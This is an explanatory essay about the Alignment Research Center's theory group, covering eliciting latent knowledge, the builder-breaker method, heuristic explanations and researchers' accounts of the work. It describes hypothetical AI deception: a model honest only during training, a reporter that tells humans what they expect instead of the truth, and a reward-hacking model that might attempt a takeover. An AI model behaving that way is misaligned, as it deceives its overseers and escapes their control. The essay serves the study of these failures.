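# Researchers' own accounts of doing theory at the Alignment Research Center

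## What is ARC's theory group, and who has written about working there?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research on the safety of artificial intelligence. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who previously ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in 2021. ARC states on its home page that its mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. In practice, this means training a system to be helpful and honest when it could instead learn to manipulate and deceive. Its researchers come mostly from pure mathematics, theoretical computer science and physics. They study why a given neural network behaves the way it does, and whether anyone can write the reason down precisely enough to calculate with it.

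ARC once had a second group, ARC Evals, which tested what existing AI models could do. In August 2023, Beth Barnes announced an ARC Evals report on how language-model agents handle realistic autonomous tasks, and the LessWrong forum still files her post under its topic page *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. ARC Evals is now a separate organisation, METR, and ARC warns job applicants not to confuse the two. From here on, "ARC" means only the theory group.

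ARC's theory group is small. In June 2023, in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC described a team of three permanent members (Christiano, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton) and a few temporary ones. In January 2024 it added a note that it had paused hiring. A 2025 job posting, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, lists four permanent members and zero to three temporary ones. Newcomers usually start as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expects to keep a third to a half of them.

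On 20 September 2026, ARC's *Full-time researchers* page listed five people: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. One more person runs operations. The list did not include Xu, or Eric Neyman and George Robinson, whose names appear on earlier ARC work, but it doesn't show when or why anyone left. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano wrote that the group would "likely grow rapidly over the next few months". He was looking for a chief of staff and for an engineer to hand more of ARC's technical work to language models.

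### What the group is trying to do

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to lower a "loss", a score of how badly it does on its training examples. Developers can test the network only on the inputs they think to try. Christiano describes three steps by which ARC wants to get past that limit: find an explanation of the network's behaviour during training, use it to predict what the network will do in situations that nobody can test, and include the prediction in the loss so that training discourages bad outcomes before they happen. His example is a model that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training. Testing would never expose such a model, but an explanation of why it tells the truth ought to. Humans don't need to be able to read the explanation. Neyman wrote in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that it would be a text in a formal language,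 possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and that an algorithm would read it and make the predictions.

Three terms recur in almost everything ARC's researchers have written.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report information it has even when the evidence humans can see is misleading. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), written by a physicist who visited for two weeks, gives a typical example. A company trains a model to predict security-camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look fine, while something inside it represents the fact that the footage no longer matches the room. The people relying on the model want to know about that mismatch, but ordinary training doesn't reward the model for reporting it, because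 the model is scored on how well it predicts the footage.

A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a network behaves as it does, built from heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument supports an estimate without proving it, and can be revised when someone points out a further consideration. In Neyman's example, a model's output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are unrelated, multiplying their probabilities gives an estimated chance of catastrophe of one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Finding that figure by running the model on random inputs would take around 10<sup>18</sup> runs. Someone who knows this structure can instead test each condition separately, which takes about a million runs each, or three million in total. The resulting estimate is not a proof, because it relies on a presumption of independence,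 which holds only until someone gives a reason to think the conditions are related. If two of the three turned out always to occur together, the estimate would rise a millionfold, to one in 10<sup>12</sup>. A heuristic explanation of a real network would have to record far more structure, including any such links.

The search for such explanations seems worthwhile because of the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. Christiano credits the name to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose paper on why mathematicians believe unproved statements was also the starting point for a post by Neyman on the Alignment Research Center's blog. Winer gives a numerical example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). A reversible circuit shuffles strings of bits, and a randomly chosen one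 should act much like a random shuffle. With four bits there are 16 strings and about 21 trillion ways to rearrange them, so the chance that a random circuit leaves every string where it was is about one in 21 trillion. Anyone who came across a circuit that did this would expect to find a reason, perhaps that its second half undoes the first. ARC likewise expects that when a trained neural network performs far better than its arithmetic would naively suggest, it does so for a reason that can be stated. Heuristic arguments often fail, Winer writes, but the conjecture is that when one does, a more sophisticated argument accounts for the failure.

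### How the goal changed, 2021 to 2026

The words "explanation" and "heuristic" run through ARC's writing from 2022 onwards, but the immediate target moved several times, and so did the people.

- 2021: Christiano founds ARC, and the group publishes its report on ELK. It offers prizes for proposed solutions, and on 9 March 2022 Xu posts the results.
- 2022: ARC turns to heuristic arguments as a route to ELK. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a blog post from late in the year, it divides the plan into three challenges: make "explanation" a formal notion, find sufficiently specific explanations for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of a particular explanation. The author expects significant progress on the first and third within six months and names the second as the main technical risk. Neyman arrives as an intern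 in the same year.
- 2023: Three permanent researchers advertise for colleagues in June. David Matolcsi, a mathematician, joins in October.
- 2024: ARC describes its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which takes networks apart to see how they compute, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification. In September Xu posts on hidden backdoors in models and on tail risk, the chance of very rare and very bad outputs. The group also runs experiments on estimating rare outputs in language models.
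- 2025: Matolcsi leaves in January. ARC pauses hiring in April. Over the year it reorganises its work around the matching sampling principle (MSP), the conjecture that reasoning from a network's weights can estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same computing time. By late 2025 Hilton is executive director, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton* page; MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers.
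- 2026: ARC launches a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimation algorithms, and by late May Winer has published his overview of the agenda. In August Christiano returns as executive director, and Hilton becomes vice-president of research.

The change in 2025 matters most for reading the accounts. Until then, ARC was mainly trying to define what a good explanation is. Afterwards, it was trying to outperform random sampling, and could check numerically whether it had done so in a particular case. Someone who left in January 2025 and someone who began writing for ARC later that year are therefore describing rather different jobs. Winer makes a similar point about Matolcsi's criticism of the agenda, the best known, which came out before much of what ARC now considers central.

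### Who has written, and with what at stake

Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page, and has shaped ARC's agenda since the beginning. No one is better placed to say what ARC intends, but no one has a greater stake in it. He is the founder, the executive director and one of three board members, and the post explaining his return is also a recruitment notice. When he compares ARC's agenda with rival attempts at a full understanding of neural networks, he calls his preference "my own biased view". To his credit, he also makes a testable prediction that if ARC's current bet fails, there is a significant probability that the group will find out within six to twelve months. His account is good evidence of the plan and his reasons for it, but much weaker evidence that the plan will work.

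Hilton wrote his doctoral thesis in set theory at the University of Leeds, then worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. He has been at ARC since at least June 2023 and has led it for part of that time. His 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* covers the language-model experiments of 2024 and the theory that followed. Like Christiano, he speaks as a manager who is hiring. The talk is about the research, so it helps show which problems the researchers made progress on but contains little about what the work felt like.

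Xu is the most useful writer on the early years. He was announcing ARC's prize results by March 2022, and that August he published *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a first-hand description of method. He wrote it before most of the difficulties that later accounts describe, so it records how the work was supposed to go but cannot show how well the method worked. Matolcsi names Xu and Christiano as the two people who thought most about the big-picture questions. Xu's profile on the LessWrong forum still gives ARC as his employer, but ARC's staff page does not list him.

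Neyman came from theoretical computer science. According to MATS's *Eric Neyman* page, his doctoral research at Columbia was on algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, which applies the tools of computer science to questions about belief and evidence. Of the researchers below the leadership, he has observed ARC the longest, from his first internship in 2022 to at least 2025. That gives some weight to his statement that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen there. The same post invites readers to apply for a job at ARC. Neyman's forum profile still listed ARC as his employer in May 2026, but four months later the staff page did not include his name.

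Winer is a statistical physicist. When the visiting physicist met him in 2025, he was still a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, officially affiliated with ARC. ARC's list of his posts starts that year, so he can say little first-hand about the earlier period. His post is unusually frank for an employer's blog. He says he does not speak for ARC, and he concedes that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the kind of structure it hopes to detect in trained networks. Employees gain nothing by admitting this publicly, which is a reason to believe him.

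The visiting physicist spent two weeks at ARC in late 2025, at Winer's invitation, working on small projects suited to a background in statistical physics. The resulting blog post is the closest thing to an outsider's account of ARC, but it is a guest's account, friendly throughout, and two weeks is too short to see a research problem go wrong. Like many of these texts, it ends with a notice that ARC is hiring. Interns have written less about working there. Neyman mentions a former intern, Gabe Wu, who wrote his undergraduate thesis on one family of ARC's estimators, but the thesis is research, and a reader would learn little from it about the job.

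Matolcsi wrote the only long account by someone who has left ARC. He worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and is now at the European AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules on advanced AI models. He notes in his posts that his views are his own and not the Commission's. His main text, a sequence of three posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), describes the central problems he saw in the research and why he came to doubt it. He followed it with a shorter, more personal piece on his forum feed, *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, addressed to people who don't believe in their own work.

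In his sequence, Matolcsi wrote that he was very sceptical by the time he left ARC, but in a later post he said that this was "not quite true" and that he had been very sceptical from the start. The correction shows that he is willing to embarrass himself for the sake of accuracy, but also that his memory of how his doubts developed had already changed once within months of his leaving. He writes that either ARC's direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the basics after more than a year of trying, and that he cannot tell which. A commenter who had taken part in the internal discussions disputed that framing, and thought that any misunderstanding concerned finer details several layers into the argument. So Matolcsi is a strong witness to what ARC could not explain to a capable mathematician on its own staff, but he does not claim to know whether the ideas are wrong.

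Matolcsi may have an incentive to criticize ARC, because he has to justify his decision to quit and has since used his feed to advertise openings at his new employer. But he calls ARC a very good workplace with kind colleagues who listened to his doubts, and he doesn't accuse those who stayed of anything. There is no sign of a quarrel on ARC's part either. Matolcsi thanked ARC for supporting him while he wrote the sequence, much of which was negative. ARC then gave the critique an entry on its own blog, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, which linked to all three posts and recommended them to anyone who wanted to understand the objections.

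## How do ARC's theorists say they attack a problem?

In its early years, ARC's usual method was to propose a way of training an AI system and then try to imagine a world in which that approach would fail. ARC published its report on ELK in December 2021 and recommended it, in the announcement *ARC's first technical report*, as the clearest introduction to the group's problems and methods.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, a way the model and the world could be, in which the strategy might go wrong. The builder then says what they hope the training would produce in that case, and the breaker describes something bad that the same training could produce instead. The builder may object that this scenario is impossible,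 often by asking for more detail until it contradicts itself. If the objection works, the breaker has to find another scenario; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

To win a round of the ELK game, the breaker has to show that the model understood a question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew that the answer was wrong. ARC's theorists have no formal definition of "knew", but they think they can manage without one for now because every proposal so far fails in blatant cases. A blatant case would be a model that correctly predicts what the camera will show because it has worked out that someone will swap the diamond for a fake, but then answers that the real diamond is still there.

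The builder and the breaker both leave out some detail. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder adds detail only if the breaker gets stuck. ARC's theorists compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it if they had to.

### One round, with a diamond in a vault

The ELK report's main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI running it contains a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the diamond safe while another replaces it with a fake, and the two videos could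 look identical.

The builder's first proposal is to ask the AI what happened. They give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Because nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, the builder trains the reporter only on easy ones, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. The builder hopes the reporter will still answer honestly in the hard cases.

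The breaker replies by supposing that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, so that fixing some of them gives probabilities for the others. People also reason with a Bayes net in this test case, but with different variables. A person might think of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. Two very different reporters would then do equally well in training:

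- The direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts its position into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

In the easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and the training score doesn't favour the direct translator. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. But when a robber fools the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

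The builder first tries to fix the problem by collecting better data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this training example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

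That defeats the original human simulator, but the breaker can describe a more thorough one. It checks the video for all hundred flaws, as an ideally careful person would, and so matches the operator's labels, but it still uses only what people know. If the AI later finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human understands, this reporter will miss it, even though the predictor had to account for the attack to predict the video.

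The builder can try to expand what people know by having AI assistants help them do science. But giving people an understanding of something may take much more computation than training a network that predicts it, and ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more computation than ordinary training. Another scheme would search directly for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions. In the worst case, though, that model might contain nothing that a person would recognise as a diamond.

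After these failures, Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough and that training would have to depend on how a reporter computes its answers. The failures also led them to a narrower problem they call ontology identification, which is working out how the variables in a model's representation of the world correspond to human concepts.

Their later proposals penalise features that a human simulator ought to have. One penalises the reporter for relying on calculations that the predictor makes late. The predictor should infer that the diamond is gone before it finishes predicting what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could stop early, while a human simulator would need the whole predicted video. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. The predictor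 can then predict what people will believe before it can predict whether the theft will happen, so a reporter rewarded for stopping early may say that the diamond is safe. None of the proposals in the ELK report works in the worst case, although the authors thought that some had made it harder for the bad reporter to succeed.

### Why assume the worst?

ARC's theorists reject a strategy if they can imagine one way it could fail, even an unlikely one. This looks like a very strict standard. Their main reason for it is that a safety method that relies on people being able to outsmart an AI system could stop working soon after the system becomes better than people at something important. There might be little warning and not enough time to invent a replacement.

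The size of the possible loss matters too. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already allows for the chance that things go well. He thought the loss from the worst possible alignment failure would be close to total.

ARC's theorists also thought that the worst case might be easier to work on than the realistic one. Researchers can reason about a simple imaginary model in an afternoon, whereas an experiment takes much longer and might be impossible with today's models. The theorists agreed that no real network is a tidy Bayes net, but they expected real networks to do something similar at least some of the time, and they saw no reason why a messier model would be easier to keep honest.

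I find the second part of that answer more convincing than the first, but neither shows that a rejected strategy would fail in practice. ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that these situations "may or may not come up in practice". A counterexample shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work. Someone choosing a safety method for a model next month would also want to know how likely the failure is, and the game is not designed to estimate that.

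The case for waiting was stronger by 2026, because AI systems had begun to misbehave in ways that researchers could study directly. But Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that watching current methods fail probably won't reveal how to fix them. He thinks a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for reward would only have to get smarter, without changing in any conceptually surprising way, to try to take over the US government. If he is right, researchers can do much of the necessary thinking in advance. The case for waiting would become much stronger if more capable models failed in ways that nobody expected.

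### Xu's advice for the days in between

The builder-breaker game specifies what counts as a move but doesn't explain how theorists think of one. Xu tried to explain this in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (August 2022), and says that most of the content came out of long conversations with Christiano. He describes theory as more like experimental science than the picture he thinks many people have, of a theorist sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives. In his account, the theorist explores examples, such as thought experiments, small calculations and toy models, then forms a hypothesis and tries to refute it.

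Xu divides the work into four modes. The researcher decides what should happen in real situations, translates that into requirements for simple ones, writes an algorithm that meets the requirements, and looks for cases where it fails. He usually spends a day or two in one mode, and would start to worry if he hadn't switched after about three. He recommends taking some "potshots" at the full problem before starting this cycle, in case the problem is easy. He counts most of the proposals in the ELK report as potshots. ARC thought there was a real chance that one would work, but none did.

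One of his toy models reduces the vault to a few logical statements. Let *d* mean that the diamond is present, and let *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> mean that someone has hacked the first or second camera. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

*x* = *d* OR *h*<sub>1</sub>

*y* = *d* OR *h*<sub>2</sub>

An honest reporter should answer *d*, whether the diamond is present. It should not answer "*x* AND *y*", whether both cameras show a diamond, because this is the same as *d* OR (*h*<sub>1</sub> AND *h*<sub>2</sub>), which is also true if someone has hacked both cameras and taken the diamond. Xu wasn't sure about a third candidate, which says yes only when the diamond is present and neither camera has been hacked.

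Xu then considers what happens if the two hacks always occur together. A single variable *h* can replace both, and each camera's output becomes *d* OR *h*. Swapping *d* and *h* now changes nothing, so nothing in the model shows which one represents the diamond. Xu advises going back to the real situation, checking whether the problem still looks solvable there, and asking what structure the toy model left out. He doesn't take the symmetry as proof that ELK is impossible.

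He stresses being specific above all. He finds an example about "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" too vague, and would rather generate strings of 1,000 bits by an exact statistical rule and call a string a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1. He also recommends asking what one hopes to learn from a calculation before starting it, then having the courage to finish it even if it proves tedious. When there are several possible next steps, he prefers to try many of them briefly rather than follow one a long way, because work on one often helps with the others and any one could be a dead end.

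Before he has a result, Xu judges his progress by whether concrete examples or algorithms have accumulated over days and weeks. He warns against settling for a feeling of greater understanding that isn't tied to any of them. He struggled mostly with the lack of good feedback from the real world. It is often hard to tell what a proposed algorithm would do in a realistic case, so rejecting it depends on judging which failures are plausible. An elaborate algorithm may also pass every toy test only because the examples were so easy that a preference for simple answers would have solved them all.

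Xu gives no detailed example from ELK for two of the four modes, writing the algorithm and finding where it fails, saying it would require too much background. These two modes are the central moves of the game, so a newcomer would still have to learn them from someone at ARC or from the ELK report.

One commenter objected that Xu's advice would have kept Charles Darwin off the *Beagle*. Darwin spent five years exploring without a fixed goal, and after noticing that species change, he took about a year and a half to work out why, with long stretches without concrete progress. The commenter accepted that Xu was describing only one kind of research. I still think the objection is a good one against using Xu's test to decide when to abandon an idea, since a few weeks without progress don't show that a direction is hopeless. It is a weaker objection to Xu's dislike of unguided exploration, because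 Darwin was surrounded by real animals that could surprise him, and someone inventing their own examples is less likely to be surprised.

### What happened when outsiders played

In early 2022 ARC invited anyone to propose a solution to ELK, partly to teach more people its way of working. It offered $5,000 for a strategy that a breaker could defeat only with a counterexample not yet described. A promising strategy that ARC had not considered could win $50,000. By then a proposal had to handle nine listed difficulties. An entrant's post, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, described the task as getting an AI to tell the truth "in a contrived hypothetical situation".

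ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later ran ARC, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. In *ELK prize results* (March 2022), it announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

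In one good entry, Marks proposed penalising answers that change abruptly when the situation has barely changed. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts a screen showing a film of the untouched diamond in front of the camera, taking half as long to do it each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record this. Very little has changed in the vault since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator would give nearly the same answers, but a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe".

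ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning. With that predictor, an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly, and the penalty could favour the human simulator.

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the contest entries, and wrote that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and different people's proposals converged more than it had expected. The contest is weak evidence that ARC had already found most of the good ideas, because entrants had ARC's report and its list of counterexamples to work from, and so were likely to start in the same places.

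### Are imagined failures good enough feedback?

Many machine-learning researchers told ARC that theoretical alignment work lacks good feedback and is too weakly connected to the actual risks. An engineer eventually sees a bad design fail, but a theorist can spend months revising a strategy to prevent a failure that would never have happened, or overlook a failure that would happen.

Christiano and colleagues say that they share many of these concerns and expect many questions in alignment theory to be subtly misconceived. But they say their game avoids the worst of the problem because they use only strategies and counterexamples that they believe they could make precise. If they try to make one precise and can't, they count that as a failure to learn from. They say they very rarely argue about whether a counterexample defeats a strategy. They also say they can test many strategies on paper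 in the time it would take to implement one.

Precision helps with scenarios that contradict themselves, but the players can't use it to tell whether a consistent scenario is realistic or whether they have overlooked a worse one. The contest also required more judgement than their reply might suggest. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves. Judging was harder than in an ordinary round of the game, though, because the rules required ARC to decide whether a counterexample was new as well as whether it worked.

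ARC's researchers' forecasts also help assess the method. In December 2021 they hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why ELK is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture at 25%. In 2022 ARC turned to heuristic arguments. That might mean that the game had exposed the real difficulty, or only that it had stopped producing useful ideas, and the forecasts are too loosely worded to settle which. ARC's 2025 target, matching random sampling, is easier to check.

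Christiano has also changed his mind about how much of the field's effort should go into inventing methods. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says he is mostly proud of *Prosaic AI alignment*, his 2016 essay about aligning AI systems built with familiar techniques, but thinks it focused too much on new methods and too little on scientific understanding. He attributes this largely to the essay's scope, but says he also underrated scientific understanding at the time. He now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" going to the most promising new methods. ARC's own plan seems to belong to that smaller share, because he presents it as a backup in case existing methods break down.

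## What was the daily work like, compared with academic theory?

In its 2023 advertisement for researchers, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told applicants that they would work on problems independently and check in often with a research advisor, for example twice a week. ARC would usually break a problem into smaller ones first. The group also met once a week, often to discuss which research to prioritise. Everyone spent a significant part of their time on that question, and ARC wanted newcomers to join in because the team was still small.

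Some of the problems ARC offered in 2023 were pure mathematics, such as matrix completion, which asks how to fill in the missing entries of a partly known grid of numbers. Others were much looser, such as finding "gliders", small patterns that travel across the board in a grid simulation called the Game of Life. A lot of the work fell between the two. For example, ARC had a method for estimating a network's output by carrying statistical summaries of the inputs through it layer by layer. ARC knew the method had faults and wanted people to fix them.

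In a job posting two years later, the Alignment Research Center estimated that a typical researcher spent about 25% of their time collaborating. It didn't mention twice-weekly check-ins, though they may have continued. In both postings, the Center gave a salary range of $150,000 to $400,000 for most people and described a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a phone call and a day of interviews at the office.

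ARC's office is in Constellation, a co-working space in Berkeley. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist recalls learning on the first tour that 15 to 20 AI safety organisations worked there, more than the physicist had known existed worldwide. Constellation served three meals a day, and the physicist made a point of sitting at different tables. People mostly talked about their work, but also about consciousness and the differences between Mandarin and Cantonese. ARC's neighbours included Redwood Research, a larger AI safety group, and Eleos AI, which works on how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient.

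The visitor had expected more abstract work, since ARC was known for being unusually theoretical and ELK had made sense as philosophy but hadn't given the visitor any ideas for experiments. At the office, the visitor found the problems "astonishingly concrete". Day to day, the researchers argued at a whiteboard about how to solve a hard combinatorics problem. They had their own projects, met regularly to work through obstacles, gave talks and published papers. The visitor thought ARC ran very much like a university computer science lab.

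Matolcsi, in *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, and in the discussion below it, described a very different routine. He spent most of his 15 months asking Christiano and Xu variations of the same three questions:

- ARC wanted to estimate the chance of very rare outputs, but only "as well as the model knows". What does that mean?
- ARC wanted to flag outputs that look right for the wrong reason. How could it do that without raising a false alarm whenever anything unfamiliar happened?
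- What does it mean for a heuristic argument to explain a behaviour, and what kind of mathematical object is such an argument?

Christiano and Xu always answered kindly, and their answers sounded convincing enough that he usually had no reply. He then went back to his room to think and found that he hadn't understood. He joked that when he left, ARC should have replaced him with a rock with the words "Isn't this clearly impossible?" on it.

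Both accounts could be accurate, because ARC had at least two kinds of job. Matolcsi compared the agenda to building a bridge across the Atlantic. In his comparison, the mathematical and empirical researchers, who studied tiny neural networks, were laying bricks in Liverpool. The conceptual researchers, who were working out how they would use heuristic arguments that nobody yet had, were building the road in New York. Matolcsi worked on conceptual questions. The visitor arrived almost a year after he left, when ARC had reorganised around problems with numerical answers, and was given small projects on the mathematical and empirical side.

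Matolcsi was unhappy about the research, but he called ARC "a very good workplace" and really enjoyed being there, apart from the guilt of thinking that his work wasn't useful.

### How far the comparison with a university holds

ARC's advertisements describe the work as "often somewhat similar" to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science, and the 2025 version adds machine learning. ARC lists the 2023 advertisement among Hilton's posts, so the comparison probably comes from someone who knew academic mathematics well. But he was also trying to recruit academics, so he had little reason to dwell on the differences.

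One difference is how ARC chooses its problems. The visitor found the combinatorics stimulating, but noted that ARC was solving these problems to help make AI systems safe, not for their own sake. That is partly why everyone spent so much time on prioritisation. But ARC didn't always keep working on a problem that was important to its plan. By the time Neyman posted a conjecture that ARC had formulated in 2023, the group hadn't worked on it directly for a while, even though ARC's belief in its whole agenda rested partly on that conjecture.

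ARC's researchers also work with terms they haven't finished defining. For example, the matching sampling principle calls for an estimator that is "mechanistic" and as fast and accurate as random sampling. In his 2025 post for ARC, Neyman gave formulas for speed and accuracy but wrote that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator has to deduce the answer from the network's structure, and may not assume that the outputs it hasn't seen resemble those it has.

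Neyman gives the example of a network that takes 20 bits as input, so it has about a million possible inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator should revise its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so it should answer 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001. It may answer 1 only if given a structural reason why the network always outputs 1.

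Although 100 identical results are strong evidence about an ordinary network, ARC wants the rule because training could produce a network that behaves well on exactly the inputs people are likely to try.

ARC's staff decide case by case what counts as a mechanistic method. Neyman's rule of thumb, which he admitted was not entirely correct, was that such a method avoids random sampling. Winer explained in his 2026 overview for ARC that an estimator may still choose at random which parts of a system to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the other parts are similar. He also warned readers that the overview would not give them a complete sense of the concept.

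ARC has had to revise the conjecture. Neyman's first version let the estimator read a short explanation of the network, but that explanation could just state the answer. The current version prevents this by testing the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for a short explanation to list the answers.

Neither Neyman nor Winer compares this way of working with his old field. Neyman thinks ARC's staff have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the conjecture to guide their research. Winer thinks solving particular problems has clarified the big picture, which has led to further solutions. That is plausible, but newcomers have to depend on their colleagues' judgement. They can check whether an algorithm is faster than sampling, but in a borderline case they would have to ask someone at ARC whether it is mechanistic.

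### Publishing late, or not at all

None of ARC's staff seems to have compared the pressure to publish there with the pressure at a university. ARC does publish in academic venues. For example, Lecomte lists a paper on hidden backdoors, written with Christiano, Hilton and Xu, that appeared at ITCS 2025, a theoretical computer science conference. ARC considers applicants with no research record and usually judges them by how they do as visitors, so publications seem to matter less for getting in than they might elsewhere. Applicants who want to go straight to a permanent job do need a clear research record.

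Results can take a long time to appear. In 2025 Neyman summarised three lines of progress and wrote that none was ready for publication, though ARC hoped to publish them in the coming months. One was an algorithm for networks with random weights. ARC had experimental evidence and a proof sketch for it but was still working out the full proof, which explains at least part of the delay. ARC later posted some of its general estimation methods on its blog. The 2023 conjecture is a clearer case of delay, because outsiders could read it only after ARC had moved on to other things.

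The longest delay was in explaining the agenda itself. Soon after he joined, Matolcsi noticed that many of the questions ARC was working on weren't written down anywhere, so even people thinking of applying knew little about them. He volunteered to write them up, including the obstacles, and ARC supported the idea. But he repeatedly found he couldn't present the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who had the fullest picture of it. He kept putting the project off until he understood them better, but he never did. He published after leaving ARC, reasoning that his memory would only get worse.

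Matolcsi apologised for this, writing that his failure to deliver was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its agenda. He may be too hard on himself. Hilton had already published an overview, *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, and Christiano or Xu could have written a fuller one. By Matolcsi's own account, nobody at ARC stopped him from publishing. He held back because he was comparing his drafts with an understanding of the agenda that only two other people had in full.

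Even in 2026, few people seemed to know the whole plan. In his overview, Winer said the most neglected part of the agenda was the question of what an AI system should be aligned to. He thought that working on it productively required a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent grasp of the wider field, and that few people had both. He hoped to become one of them. In August, Christiano said he had a lot more to write about why ARC might succeed and planned to write it over the coming months.

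### What people say about changing fields

The staff have said surprisingly little about moving from academic theory to ARC, and most of what they have said is about motivation.

Neyman had finished an internship of four to five months at ARC and was about to start full time when he wrote an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that, for someone with his interests, ARC offered just about the most intellectually interesting work in the world, and also about the most impactful work he could do. He thought he was lucky to find both in one job.

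He was less happy with the community around it. He saw a status hierarchy in Berkeley's effective altruism circles of a kind he hadn't noticed among his college friends. He suspected this was because people in Berkeley shared the same goals and so agreed on who was good at the important things. He also thought, less confidently, that the community made it harder for him to have original thoughts, perhaps because he spent too little time alone or because there was a "party line" about which opinions were right. He took a room in a "chill" group house and decided that the job was worth the drawbacks.

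Neyman was comparing a social scene with college, not ARC's office with his department at Columbia, but his worry is also relevant to an office full of safety organisations. The visitor thought that sharing a building helped ideas spread between groups. Two weeks is long enough to enjoy that benefit, but may be too short to notice if everyone has started to think alike.

Lecomte describes his move in one dry sentence on his homepage. He used to work on computational complexity, particularly circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that small circuits cannot compute certain functions. Since 2023 he has been "reorienting towards slightly more useful things", involving some learning theory and algorithms. He was still a doctoral student at Stanford then and graduated in 2025, so the change was gradual. MATS's *Victor Lecomte* page calls it a pivot to AI safety research. Neither page describes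 how the daily work differs.

Matolcsi had thought of himself mainly as a mathematician, and he was bad at coding. Few other places in AI safety employed mathematicians, and those looked even less promising to him than ARC. In a later post he wrote that he enjoys enforcing regulation at the European AI Office more than any of his earlier roles, including ARC, mathematical research and a finance internship. He had assumed research was the most interesting kind of work without having tried any other. He did not say whether he had preferred ARC or academic mathematics.

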